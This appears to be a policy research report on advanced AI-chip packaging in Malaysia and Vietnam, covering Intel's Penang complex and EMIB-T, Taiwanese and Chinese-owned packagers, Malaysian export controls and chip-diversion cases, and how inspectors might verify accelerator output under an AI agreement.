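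Intel's new complex in Penang is the strongest reason to expect accelerator packaging in Southeast Asia. Intel intends to use it for Foveros, which stacks dies on top of one another, and for EMIB, its bridge-based packaging, which can be used for accelerators. But the complex is years late, and Intel has tied few of its AI chip plans specifically to Penang.

### Five years of promises

In 2021 Intel pledged to invest $7 billion in Malaysia. AFP says the money was for a packaging plant in Penang, but Cheng reported that it also covered another assembly and test factory at Kulim, on the mainland near Penang. Evertiq's *Intel to invest additional $208 million in Malaysia* (2025) puts the cost of the Penang packaging plant alone at $2.9 billion.

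When Cheng visited in August 2023, Intel aimed to quadruple capacity for its most advanced packaging by 2025, partly by opening the Penang plant. Intel vice-president Robin Martin told reporters that Malaysia would eventually become the company's biggest base for stacking dies. Intel gave no date for mass production there.

The Penang complex played no part in meeting the 2025 target. Intel lost $16.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024 and cut its capital spending sharply. By early 2025 it had paused the Penang project indefinitely and moved the last group of engineers there to New Mexico, according to CRN Asia's *Intel's Malaysian packaging complex set for first-phase operations this year* (2026).

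Lip-Bu Tan became Intel's chief executive in March 2025 and told employees that the company had invested too early and at too many sites. From then on, it would expand factories only when customers had committed to using them. On 1 December 2025, Tan met Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, who announced that Intel would invest another 860 million ringgit (about $208 million).

Anwar said this money would help make Malaysia Intel's centre for assembly and testing, but TrendForce, citing the website TechPowerUp, reported that it would pay to finish the packaging complex. Anwar's account fits later events slightly better, because a year later Intel still described the complex as 99 per cent complete.

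In March 2026 Anwar said the complex would start operating that year. Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs Intel's foundry business, had briefed him on a first phase covering assembly and testing for advanced packaging. Intel seems to have kept to that schedule, although it started with only part of the work planned for the complex.

### Why the complex stayed 99 per cent complete for a year

Anwar said in December 2025 that the Penang plant was 99 per cent complete. Intel gave the same figure at a press briefing on 4 December 2026, according to *HBM 3사 검증 마친 인텔…AI 대응 첨단 패키징 강화* (권, 2026) in the Korean newspaper ETNews. A plant that was really one per cent short of production would not normally remain so for twelve months.

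The figure almost certainly describes the buildings. InvestPenang's *Intel CEO’s Meeting with Penang Chief Minister* (2025), a press release from the state's investment agency, applies it to 12 billion ringgit that Intel had spent on "infrastructure". That is $2.9 billion at the exchange rate implied by Anwar's announcement (about 4.13 ringgit to the dollar), the same amount Evertiq gives for the whole plant.

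Most of the remaining spending is on machinery. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation for the Penang complex over two years from 2027, according to a report on the December briefing by the Korean site iNews24 (권, 2026, *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*). If the $2.9 billion includes little equipment, the project is only about half finished in terms of spending. The two sums total $5.6 billion, which would fit within the 2021 pledge. The new spending may therefore be a delayed purchase of tools that Intel always meant to buy rather than an expansion of the plan.

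The machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, and Intel then needs time to install them and show that they work reliably. Tools ordered at the start of 2027 would therefore probably begin useful production near the end of that year, and those bought with the 2028 money would follow in late 2028 or 2029. Intel could package some accelerators in Penang sooner if it has already installed suitable machines for the first phase, but large volumes before 2028 look unlikely.

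Nobody has published a capacity figure for the complex, and its cost is only a rough guide to capacity. In 2023 TSMC announced a $2.9 billion packaging plant in Miaoli, Taiwan, so Intel's $5.6 billion would pay for about two such plants. But Intel will use part of the complex for Foveros, which it has used largely for its own processors. Penang could become a significant source of accelerators without coming close to the capacity of TSMC, which has several large sites and is still adding to them.

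### What Intel does in Malaysia now

Journalists who toured Intel's Malaysian plants in 2023 described a conventional assembly business split between two sites. Intel prepared and sorted dies at Kulim. SoyaCincau (2023) reported rows of machines there, each with 20 cells for testing dies, and small automated vehicles that fetched stacks of dies from storage. Intel then sent the good dies across the strait to its Penang Assembly and Test plant, where machines attached them to substrates.

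That plant could not do Foveros at the time. Notebookcheck found on a tour the same year that Intel was doing the Foveros packaging for Meteor Lake, a PC processor then in production, in New Mexico. Penang's long experience was therefore more in the steps around advanced packaging than in the dense connections.

TrendForce reports that Intel will sort and prepare dies at the new complex as well as run EMIB and Foveros lines there, which would put more of the work on one site. Inspectors could then compare the number of good dies found at sorting with the number of finished and scrapped packages without following a shipment between two plants.

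Intel's newest building, PG18, makes it harder to tell how far along the complex is. 권 of iNews24 reports that the packaging plant is 99 per cent built, and separately describes PG18 as a new assembly and test plant that started initial operation in 2026 and will hold its opening ceremony in January 2027. Kamil's account of the prime minister's March statement (*Anwar*, 2026) also lists the packaging complex separately from assembly and test manufacturing.

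However, Kwon of ETNews reports from the same December briefing that the advanced packaging plant itself is starting first-phase assembly and testing this year. That sounds like the same operation under another name. The two accounts are compatible if PG18 is an assembly and test building within the larger Penang project, near the building where Intel will install its denser packaging lines. This is the most likely reading, though Intel could also have opened an ordinary assembly plant at about the same time. Either way, the January ceremony won't mean that the whole complex is running.

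Although PG18 is an assembly plant, inspectors should take it seriously. EMIB has no separate chip-on-wafer step like that of CoWoS. Machines attach the processor and memory directly to a substrate that already contains the bridges, so an assembly building with accurate enough bonding machines could produce complete accelerators from substrates prepared at another plant. An agreement that listed only "advanced packaging plants" might therefore leave out the building where EMIB accelerators are assembled.

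### How EMIB-T differs from earlier EMIB

Intel has used EMIB for years in its own server processors, including Sapphire Rapids and Granite Rapids. In the basic version, the bridge blocks power from coming straight up from the substrate, so Intel has to route it around the bridge. A later version, EMIB-M, adds capacitors to the bridge. These store small amounts of charge and steady the voltage when the current a chip draws changes suddenly.

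EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias, tiny vertical conductors that run through the bridge and let power reach the dies from directly below. This matters most where a processor connects to its memory, because HBM moves data over a very large number of connections at once and needs stable power to do so. TrendForce reports that Intel is preparing EMIB-T for HBM4, the newest generation of this memory. At the December briefing, Lee Seok-hee, who leads Intel's packaging and back-end manufacturing and used to run SK hynix, said that Intel had validated HBM from all three companies that make it.

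Intel has started making the first batches of a package about 120 millimetres on each side. Intel compares it with a package about 80 millimetres on each side, which has less than half the area. According to 권 of iNews24, the smaller package uses 12 bridges and the larger one 20. Intel also describes the larger package as "nine reticles". A reticle is the patterned mask that a lithography machine uses to print a circuit. The largest area the machine can print in one exposure is slightly larger than one of the two processor dies in Nvidia's B200.

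GeekRadar explains that Intel's multiple measures the combined area of the processor and memory silicon, whereas TSMC's reticle multiples measure the area of its interposer. The two companies' figures therefore can't be compared directly to determine which can build the larger chip. A larger package puts more computing power in each accelerator but doesn't necessarily mean more accelerators, so inspectors who counted packages would also have to record what was in them.

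Lee said no other company had started producing nine-reticle packages. Intel wants to reach 12 or more reticles by 2028. In the longer term, it plans a package 240 millimetres on each side, with over 200 bridges and four times the area of the package it is making now.

### What a yield of 90 per cent could mean

*Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) reported in August 2026 that EMIB-T's yield (the share of its output that works) had reached 90 per cent. The figure could refer to substrates with embedded bridges or to whole packages with the dies attached, and the cost of a failure differs greatly between the two.

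If a substrate fails before assembly, Intel loses only the substrate and its bridges. If the 90 per cent figure refers to whole packages, Intel would waste about $420 of parts, at the B200's prices, for each good accelerator, compared with less than $80 at TSMC's reported pass rate. The gap would be wider for a package with 12 stacks of HBM.

In December Lee said that the yield of substrates specifically was above Intel's year-end target. Lee saw no obstacle to reliability, but gave no figure for the yield or the target. GeekRadar notes that Intel also didn't disclose what share of its 120 mm packages worked. The best evidence in Intel's favour is therefore about substrates, the cheaper part of the process, and the 90 per cent figure from August may well have been about them too.

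A good substrate yield becomes harder to maintain as packages grow. Suppose that bridges were the only cause of failure, that each failed independently, and that one failure ruined the substrate. For 90 per cent of substrates with 20 bridges to work, Intel would need to place each bridge correctly about 99.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, only about 35 per cent of substrates with 200 bridges would work. Real failures are more complicated, but the calculation shows why Intel can't simply scale up its present process to 240 millimetres. 권 of ETNews reports that Intel is developing repair algorithms with its customers, which would presumably let a package work around some faulty connections.

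GeekRadar points out that fewer of the larger packages fit on a panel of substrate material, so each defect also wastes a larger share of the output. A new workforce in Penang would have to learn to handle these problems on a product that Intel's experienced sites have only just begun to make.

### Which AI chips Intel has won

At the December briefing, Intel named Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft as customers for its advanced packaging. Cheng's 2023 article had already listed Amazon and Cisco, along with the American government, as having committed to the technology. Cisco mainly makes networking equipment, so its chips are probably not accelerators, and Amazon designs several kinds of chip for its data centres.

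Microsoft made the clearest new commitment on 18 November 2026, when it announced that it would use EMIB in its own AI chips. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, calls Microsoft the first company to commit publicly to Intel's new packaging, and reports that the two firms also signed a long-term deal for Intel's Xeon server processors. But Microsoft did not say which chip or which package it would use, according to GeekRadar. The package could be EMIB-T or an earlier version, and Microsoft has not publicly promised to buy a specific number.

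Google may be a larger customer. TrendForce wrote in December 2025 that Google planned to use EMIB in its ninth-generation TPU in 2027, and that Meta was considering it for its MTIA accelerators. A year later, Intel named neither company. Their plans are therefore less certain than Microsoft's, though they may not have been dropped, since chip designers often keep their suppliers secret.

One customer, which Intel hasn't named, has finished a design for EMIB-T and handed it over for manufacturing. Intel also reported more than 20 test projects with customers during 2026, a sign of wide interest, though a chip designer can pay for a test chip and still choose TSMC for the product. Intel plans to move EMIB-T to volume production in 2027.

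### How much of this belongs to Penang

Intel usually announces its packaging technology, customers and factories together, but this doesn't establish that the new AI chips will come from the Penang complex. In May 2026, TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Scales EMIB Expansion in U.S., Vietnam* (2026) described Oregon as leading the expansion of EMIB, with Vietnam as another growth site and equipment from Taiwan due in the second half of the year. Edaily's *인텔, '피자처럼 굽는' 차세대 반도체 포장 기술로 AI 시장 공략* (2026) names Rio Rancho, New Mexico, as Intel's base for both EMIB and Foveros. The table shows which plans the reports connect to a specific site.

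| Plan | Place | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and preparing dies, with EMIB and Foveros lines | Penang | TrendForce |
| First phase of assembly and testing, 2026 | Penang | 권, ETNews |
| $2.7 billion of equipment and automation, from 2027 | Penang | 권, iNews24 |
| More EMIB capacity, with tools due in late 2026 | Oregon and Vietnam | TrendForce |
| First batches of EMIB-T, 2026 | Not given | 권, iNews24 |
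| Volume production of EMIB-T, 2027 | Not given | 권, ETNews |
| EMIB for Microsoft's AI chips | Not given | 권, iNews24 |

The first EMIB-T packages probably come from the United States, where Intel develops the process and has experienced staff. Penang seems better suited to a later stage, when Intel knows how to make the packages and wants to make many more. The $2.7 billion is good evidence that Intel expects to reach that stage, since Tan has said the company will build only for confirmed demand. We can't tell from that figure how much of the equipment is for EMIB-T.

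Intel could also package AI chips outside Penang. Intel says Amkor's EMIB line in South Korea is on schedule, and a customer with strong political reasons to package in the United States might pay extra to have the work done in New Mexico. Intel has an incentive to fill Penang because the buildings are already there, but the same tools could run EMIB at any of these sites.

### PSMC and the supply of silicon parts

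Intel also depends on a Taiwanese foundry, Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing (PSMC), for part of its packaging. Their packaging partnership entered mass production in 2026, according to an August report, *PSMC open to US, Singapore, Malaysia joint ventures* (Chen, 2026). PSMC's exact role isn't public, but since it makes wafers, it more plausibly supplies silicon parts, such as bridges or capacitors, than assembles finished packages.

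If PSMC does supply bridges, inspectors could use its records to check the number of packages that Intel declared. A 120-millimetre package needs 20 bridges, so a delivery of one million would be enough for at most 50,000 such packages. The check would be rough, because Intel also uses bridges in server processors and some would be wasted, but inspectors would have reason to visit a plant that received far more bridges than it could account for.

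PSMC has also said it is open to joint ventures in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. A Malaysian venture could bring the supply of silicon parts closer to Penang, though Chen doesn't link it to a specific plant. Penang would still need processor dies and HBM from abroad, so inspectors would have several chances to count those parts before they arrived.

### Who could let inspectors in

Intel owns the Penang complex, and its recent investors include the American government, SoftBank and Nvidia (Chen, 2026, *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins*). If the United States joined an AI agreement, it would have more influence over Intel than over most foreign packagers. Intel might still object to inspectors who could learn its failure rates, especially while it is trying to win customers from TSMC.

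Malaysia would have to consent as well as Intel, because the plant is on Malaysian soil. Anwar's government describes itself as a "partner and facilitator" for semiconductor investment and wants to move the country into more valuable work. It would have little reason to refuse a condition that Intel accepted if refusing meant losing the AI orders. The United States is also Malaysia's third-largest market for semiconductor exports. In 2024 it bought about $28 billion of Malaysian electrical and electronic goods, roughly half of them related to chips.

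Those ties make consent plausible, but Malaysia might want something in return, such as a promise that inspections wouldn't slow its exports or that its own officials would take part. It might also resist a system that applied to its plants while larger powers kept some of theirs closed to inspectors. Neither Intel nor the Malaysian government has addressed international inspection in public statements about the complex.

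Inspectors would find it harder to pick out AI chips in Penang than at TSMC's CoWoS plants, where nearly every wafer carries accelerators. Intel has shipped more than 150 million products that use EMIB-M or Foveros, and most of these must be processors for ordinary computers and servers, since the market for accelerators is far smaller. Counting every advanced package that left the complex would greatly overstate the number of AI chips. HBM is a better marker of AI chips. If Intel's accelerators use 12 stacks each, a shipment of 120,000 stacks to Penang should be enough for no more than 10,000 accelerators.

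## Taiwanese and Chinese-owned packaging plants in Malaysia

Penang also has large packaging plants owned by Intel's competitors and suppliers. ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, both Taiwanese, are expanding there. TF-AMD is expanding there too. It is a joint venture between the American chip designer AMD and TongFu Microelectronics, a Chinese contract packager that owns most of it. None of these companies has clearly announced a Malaysian line that joins processor dies to HBM, though SPIL may be planning something close to it.

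### ASE and SPIL

ASE opened its fifth Penang plant on 18 February 2025. ASE (2025) linked the plant to advanced packaging and demand for generative AI, and said its wider expansion would increase its floor space in Penang from about 93,000 to 316,000 square metres. Focus Taiwan's *ASE opens facility in Malaysia, aims to double capacity in AI, automotive* (2025) reported that the company wanted to double its capacity for AI and automotive electronics used in Southeast Asia. Those descriptions would fit many chips besides accelerators, such as the power controllers and network chips in AI servers, most of which ASE could package conventionally.

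ASE's original plan for its fourth and fifth plants in Penang looks like one for conventional packaging. *ASE Technology RM1.4 Billion Investment Begins With Plant Construction In Penang*, a notice on the website of Malaysia's statistics department (DOSM), gives a budget of $300 million over five years for equipment, training and about 91,000 square metres of buildings. Amkor plans to spend about $12 billion on its Arizona campus, which will have 93,000 square metres of cleanroom. Building in the United States costs more, and ASE's area figure covers all the floor space rather than just the cleanroom, but those differences are unlikely to explain a forty-fold gap in spending. The notice also describes ASE's Penang customers as suppliers of consumer, communications, industrial and automotive chips. ASE has probably raised its budget since then, because the expansion it described in 2025 is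 much larger than two plants.

SPIL is a more likely candidate for accelerator work, because TSMC already sends some of its chip-on-wafer work to SPIL in Taiwan. SPIL broke ground on a 6 billion ringgit plant at Bandar Cassia, on Penang's mainland, in May 2024. According to the Malaysian Investment Development Authority's *Siliconware Precision breaks ground on RM6b semiconductor testing and packaging facility* (2024), the company expected the plant to create nearly 3,000 skilled jobs over 15 years. The plant's listed services are wafer bumping, wafer-level packaging, flip-chip and testing. Bumping adds solder contacts to a finished wafer. Wafer-level packaging builds each chip's package before the wafer is cut apart, which suits small chips such as those in phones. None of the four services involves joining a processor to HBM on an interposer.

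A year later the plans sounded more ambitious. After a visit in July 2025, Ho and Li reported in *Penang's OSAT boom* that SPIL planned to invest about $600 million at the site by the end of that year. They added 2.5D packaging, the category that includes CoWoS, to the list. The $600 million is about two-fifths of the 6 billion ringgit, so it probably pays for a first stage.

A 2.5D line could package accelerators, but also network chips or other processors without HBM. Ho and Li name no customer or monthly volume for the line, and it isn't clear whether the plant has opened. SPIL also has good reasons to keep its most difficult work in Taiwan, near TSMC's fabs and the engineers who already know how to do it. Inspectors should therefore add Bandar Cassia to their list of sites to check, but there is too little evidence to count it as accelerator capacity yet.

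A third Taiwanese packager, Chipbond, opened a plant in Penang in early 2026, costing about 800 million ringgit. Penang Property Talk's *Chipbond opens RM800mil advanced semiconductor facility in Batu Kawan* (2026) calls the plant advanced, but lists only bumping, wafer-level packaging and testing.

### TF-AMD and Unisem

AMD once packaged its own processors in Penang and in Suzhou, China. In October 2015 it agreed to put both plants, with about 1,700 employees, into joint ventures with the company now called TongFu. TongFu took 85 per cent of the ventures and AMD kept 15 per cent. AMD (2015) valued the deal at $436 million and described TongFu as the controlling shareholder. AMD remained the plants' main customer.

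The Penang venture, TF-AMD, announced a second site in 2022 at Batu Kawan, also on the mainland. MIDA's *TF-AMD Expands its Presence in Malaysia with New Manufacturing Site* (2022) puts the investment at nearly 2 billion ringgit and the new jobs at more than 3,000. Evertiq's *TF-AMD expands with new manufacturing site in Malaysia* puts the floor space at about 139,000 square metres and gives 2023 as the planned completion date.

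TongFu's two former AMD plants package central processors, graphics processors and chips that combine the two, according to SemiMedia (2024). AMD builds many of its processors from several small dies, which are often harder to package than a single die. But a plant can mount those dies on an ordinary substrate by flip-chip, without an interposer or HBM.

TF-AMD's role in making AMD's accelerators is less clear. SemiMedia reports that TongFu's long-term agreement with AMD covers AI accelerators. In June 2023, however, DIGITIMES wrote that AMD's MI300 accelerator used TSMC's die-stacking method and CoWoS, and expected TSMC to keep most of that packaging. Both reports can be right if TSMC joins the processor to its memory and TongFu handles a later step, such as the final test. TongFu might also package accelerators of a simpler design. In either case, it is unclear whether the work goes to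 Penang or Suzhou.

TongFu could probably learn the harder packaging steps. DIGITIMES credits it with 2.5D and 3D packaging skills, and Liang's *Tongfu Microelectronics taps AMD synergy to command the AI packaging frontier* traces its advances in such packaging to the plants it bought from AMD. But an accelerator line in Penang would also need HBM. Memory makers would know they were shipping it to a Chinese-controlled company, and the American government would probably notice too.

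If TF-AMD only tests accelerators or mounts them on substrates, inspectors would track chips through it as part of the chain of custody rather than count new ones there. If it handles no accelerators, they could visit occasionally to confirm that no HBM was coming in.

Unisem, an older Malaysian contract packager controlled by China's Huatian, is less important for monitoring AI chips. It is based in Perak, the state next to Penang, and mostly does conventional packaging for products such as phones and cars, so inspectors would have little reason to visit unless it began buying HBM or the tools for fine interposer work.

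### Who decides whether inspectors enter

Penang has American, Taiwanese and Chinese-controlled plants within a short drive of one another. As with Intel's complex, Malaysia decides whether international inspectors may enter, whoever owns the plant. Nuclear inspection works the same way, since a state that accepts IAEA safeguards accepts them for the plants on its soil. Malaysia's federal government handles foreign affairs and trade, so Penang's state government could help with inspections or object to them, but could not sign a treaty.

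An owner can still make inspections easy or difficult. Inspectors need a plant's production records and staff who can explain them. If the owner objected, Malaysia could require it by law to cooperate, but the owner could respond by making its next investment elsewhere. The owner's home government could also press it to cooperate or to resist.

Malaysia's clearest statement on how it would treat different owners came on 1 December 2026, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that American companies send chips they make in the country only to the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he refused to extend such limits to investors from China or elsewhere who wanted to make chips for their own markets. Anwar said that if China set a similar condition for its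 own companies, that would be a matter for the companies, not his government.

Anwar's reasoning, though not about inspectors, suggests that under a treaty Malaysia would probably let the United States set terms for Intel's plant but would be reluctant to let it set terms for TongFu's. The export condition would make Intel's accelerators easier to track, because inspectors could compare departures from Penang with arrivals in one country. But if Malaysia treated such conditions as private business, it would have no duty to check whether a company had kept to them, so a treaty would have to create that duty.

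TF-AMD doesn't quite fit Anwar's division, because China's TongFu controls the plant but most of its work is on chips that AMD, an American company, designs and sells. AMD could make inspection a condition of its orders, and TF-AMD would find it hard to refuse because it depends on AMD's business. But AMD also depends on TongFu, which handled more than 80 per cent of AMD's assembly and testing in 2023, according to DIGITIMES. If TongFu or the Chinese government refused inspection, AMD couldn't quickly move that much work to another packager.

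Most governments, including Malaysia's, don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan might be unable to sign an AI agreement in its own name. The Taiwanese company SPIL's plant in Penang could be covered if Malaysia signed, but its plants in Taiwan would need a special arrangement. In this respect, moving a packaging line from Taiwan to Malaysia might make inspection legally simpler.

Ownership would matter much less if both the United States and China joined the agreement. Malaysia could then admit inspectors to every plant on the same terms without seeming to take sides. If only the United States and its allies joined, Malaysia would have to either exempt TF-AMD and Unisem from inspection or impose a rule on Chinese investors that Beijing had rejected.

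### Permits and trade commitments

Malaysia has a reason to avoid that choice, because its national semiconductor strategy relies on foreign companies to pay for the country's move into more valuable work. Reuters' *Malaysia a soaring semiconductor opportunity*, a sponsored article, says that Malaysia approved 70.7 billion ringgit of investment under the strategy between January 2024 and June 2025, of which 64.1 billion, or about 91 per cent, was foreign. Malaysia therefore has much to lose from a rule that drives one group of investors away.

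Malaysia's main control on AI chips dates from 14 July 2025, when the trade ministry's statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (MITI, 2025) required a permit for all exports of these chips, including those that only pass through the country. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all clause for goods that aren't on the country's list of controlled items. It requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an item if it knows or has reason to suspect that the item will be misused. The ministry presented the measure as a stopgap while it considered adding AI chips to the list, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025).

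The permit has two large gaps as a way to track chain of custody. It covers exports, but Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import the chips. Unless officials know how many chips came in, they can't tell from the permits how many should still be in the country. The permit is also required only for chips of American origin, so a Chinese-owned plant that packaged a Chinese-designed accelerator in Malaysia could presumably export it without one.

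A treaty could close both gaps through fairly ordinary legislation. Packaging plants already keep close track of the dies and memory that customers send them, so Malaysia would mainly need the power to collect and check those records. The legislation would also have to cover loose processor dies and HBM stacks entering the country, since a rule about finished AI chips might miss them.

Malaysia made further formal commitments in October 2025, when it signed a reciprocal trade agreement with the United States. The US government's summary, USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, says the two countries would cooperate on export controls and investment security. Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* says the agreement also covered technologies sensitive to national security and set US tariffs on most Malaysian goods at 19 per cent. Many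 Malaysians thought the agreement one-sided. One clause let the United States end it if Malaysia made an economic arrangement with another country, such as China, that Washington thought harmful to US interests.

Those commitments probably have no legal force today. Malaysia never ratified the agreement, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*, and on 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariff powers the deal rested on. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then declared the deal "null and void". RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) noted that neither side had given formal written notice to end it, and an American official told The Diplomat much the same (*Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal*, 2026). The agreement's formal status is therefore unclear, but an unratified deal that one party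 calls void is a weak basis for inspections.

The United States still has considerable influence. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026) reports that Malaysia is one of 14 economies facing proposed American tariffs of 15 to 35 per cent, so export controls could easily return as part of a new bargain. Washington can also act without Malaysia's agreement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026 companies have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia or transfer them within it. The rule exempts shipments to qualifying users with an American parent company if the exporter reports them. Intel could qualify on ownership, but TF-AMD could not.

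### The diversion cases

The United States has pressed Malaysia on this subject because it suspects that smugglers use the country to get AI chips into China. The known cases involve finished servers and data centres, not packaging plants, but they are the best available evidence of how well Malaysia can track chips.

On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a free trade zone at the country's main airport and seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million. The shipper had declared them as electrical components. The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another without the required permit, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which officers seized 72 servers.

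These seizures show that officers have used the 2025 permit rule to stop servers that were only passing through Malaysia. But nobody knows how many shipments got past them, so the share Malaysia catches is unknown.

Malaysia handled the Megaspeed case less well. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that the United States suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, rents data-centre space. On 10 November 2026 Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, Teoh reports, the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. The police had been looking into diversion through Malaysia since April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip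 diversion since April 2025* (2026). The home minister declined to say whether they had found evidence (Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026)).

After the United States put Megaspeed and six affiliated companies on its trade blacklist, Malaysia quickly told the operators of 117 approved data centre projects not to do business with any of the seven (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). A deputy minister had already promised to review past AI chip shipments under Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

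The accusation remains unproven. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, told the US Senate that the company had found no evidence of diversion from Malaysia. Huang also said Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed for suspicious activity. Nvidia has an interest in finding that its chips stayed where it sold them, so its finding is weak evidence that no chips were diverted.

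On 1 December, Johari asked parliament how the Americans expected enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and said that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list. Malaysian data centres also don't have to disclose their end users, though Teoh reports that people in the industry think about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves Chinese customers. Singapore's authorities complained that the United States had given them little help in their own investigation of Megaspeed.

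Malaysia would find it easier to monitor its packaging plants than its data centres. A data centre's owner, its tenants and the users of its chips may all be different companies, and any of them may be new. The packaging plants are large and fixed, and the government helped to attract them. The trade ministry already makes verification visits to data centres, so it has some officials who could be trained to inspect the plants. It would still need import records and the technical skill to recognise an accelerator before the lid is attached, and neither exists on the scale a treaty would require.

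Malaysia's willingness to enforce a chain of custody is harder to judge than its ability. The government introduced export permits under American pressure, and it acted against Megaspeed's affiliates only after Washington had blacklisted them. This suggests that Malaysia would enforce one if an important trading partner insisted and supplied the information, but would be unlikely to look for violations on its own. It may also try to bargain jointly with other Southeast Asian countries. On 6 December Anwar said that a common position would strengthen their case, and that Malaysia had begun discussing the American chip restrictions with Singapore (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)).

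## Amkor's plant in Vietnam

Amkor's factory in Bac Ninh, a province next to Hanoi, is the largest semiconductor plant in Vietnam. It makes small modules for phones and consumer devices and packages memory chips. Amkor, an American company, packages AI chips in South Korea but has announced no plan to package or test accelerators in Vietnam. The press still often presents the Bac Ninh plant as part of the AI boom.

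### Money and permits

Amkor opened the plant in October 2023 with an initial investment of about $530 million. It had planned to bring the total to $1.6 billion by 2035, but in July 2024 it received approval for the remaining $1.07 billion, 11 years early. *Semiconductor giant Amkor to triple capacity at Vietnam factory* (Tri Duc, 2025) reports that the plant did not officially begin operating until the third quarter of 2024, and that it exported $13.3 million of goods that year. The $1.6 billion is capital registered with the Vietnamese authorities, so it measures what Amkor has committed to the site, not what it has spent.

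In early 2025 Amkor asked to triple the plant's permitted output, from 1.2 billion to 3.6 billion units a year. The plant was then making 420 million units a year, according to *Amkor Vietnam to boost chip production to 3.6 billion products* (Hạ Chi, 2025). That was about a third of the existing limit and less than 12 per cent of the limit it requested, so Amkor asked for the increase long before it needed it. The environmental filing that accompanied the request gave October 2025 as the expected start of stable operation, but Amkor was still moving machines into the plant in mid-2026.

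At a meeting in Incheon, South Korea, in April 2026, Amkor executives told officials from Bac Ninh that production was rising gradually and that they would keep considering new investment in the province (Hai Yen, 2026, *Amkor eyes further expansion in Bac Ninh province*). Hai Yen gives no product, amount or date for any such investment.

### Phone modules and flash memory

A system-in-package (SiP) is a small module that holds most of the parts of a subsystem, such as a phone's radio or the electronics of a wireless earbud. To make one, a plant places several chips on a small board, together with simpler parts such as capacitors and filters. It solders or wires them to the board, moulds resin over the top, often adds a metal coating to block interference, and cuts the board into separate modules. The customer can then fit one part into a device instead of dozens.

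A system-in-package (SiP) puts several dies in one package. Its parts generally communicate through the ordinary wiring of the board, so a plant can make one without an interposer or silicon bridges. SiPs are easy to confuse with accelerator packaging because both combine several dies, and because Amkor's version is usually called "Advanced SiP".

Amkor's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains the slides from its May investor day, makes the same distinction. It lists 2.5D packaging and high-density fan-out as Amkor's methods for AI and high-performance computing, and SiP under phones and consumer devices.

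The plant's other product is NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and solid-state drives. Plants usually stack NAND dies and connect them with wires along their edges. NAND is different from HBM, the memory packaged with AI accelerators, so memory packaging in Vietnam is little evidence of accelerator production.

Amkor says its new memory capacity in Bac Ninh is for phones and consumer products. Press claims about AI are often loosely worded. Hạ Chi writes that Amkor wants Bac Ninh to become the largest and most advanced site in its assembly and test network. Vietnam Investment Review's *Foreign investors pour billions into Vietnam's semiconductor sector* (2026) links new spending on testing, packaging and materials to demand from data centres. That link could hold for Vietnam as a whole, because data centres buy many things besides accelerators, including flash storage.

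Some of the AI-related investment in Vietnam is in materials. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a South Korean parts maker, plans to spend $1.85 billion on making packaging substrates in Thai Nguyen, north of Hanoi, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to add $1.85 billion semiconductor investment in Thai Nguyen* (2026). That is more than Amkor has committed to its whole plant. The factory will not assemble chips, but inspectors might want its shipping records because accelerators need large substrates. Ordinary server processors use similar substrates, so counting the substrates would give only a loose upper limit on the number of accelerators.

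### What the plant's output weighs

The environmental filing gives output in both units and tonnes, which makes it possible to calculate the weight of an average product.

| | Units a year | Tonnes a year | Grams per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in early 2025 | 420 million | 147 | 0.35 |
| Old limit | 1.2 billion | 420 | 0.35 |
| Requested limit | 3.6 billion | 1,600 | 0.44 |

The first two rows both give exactly 0.35 grams per unit, so Amkor probably multiplied its unit counts by an assumed average weight instead of weighing what it shipped. The figure is still useful, because Amkor would have based the assumption on the products it expected to make.

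An accelerator is far heavier than the average unit from Bac Ninh. Nvidia's B200 has two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each. At the usual wafer thickness of 0.775 millimetres, and with silicon's density of 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, the bare dies weigh about 2.9 grams, eight times as much as the Bac Ninh average. Even if the packager ground them to half that thickness, they would weigh four times the average.

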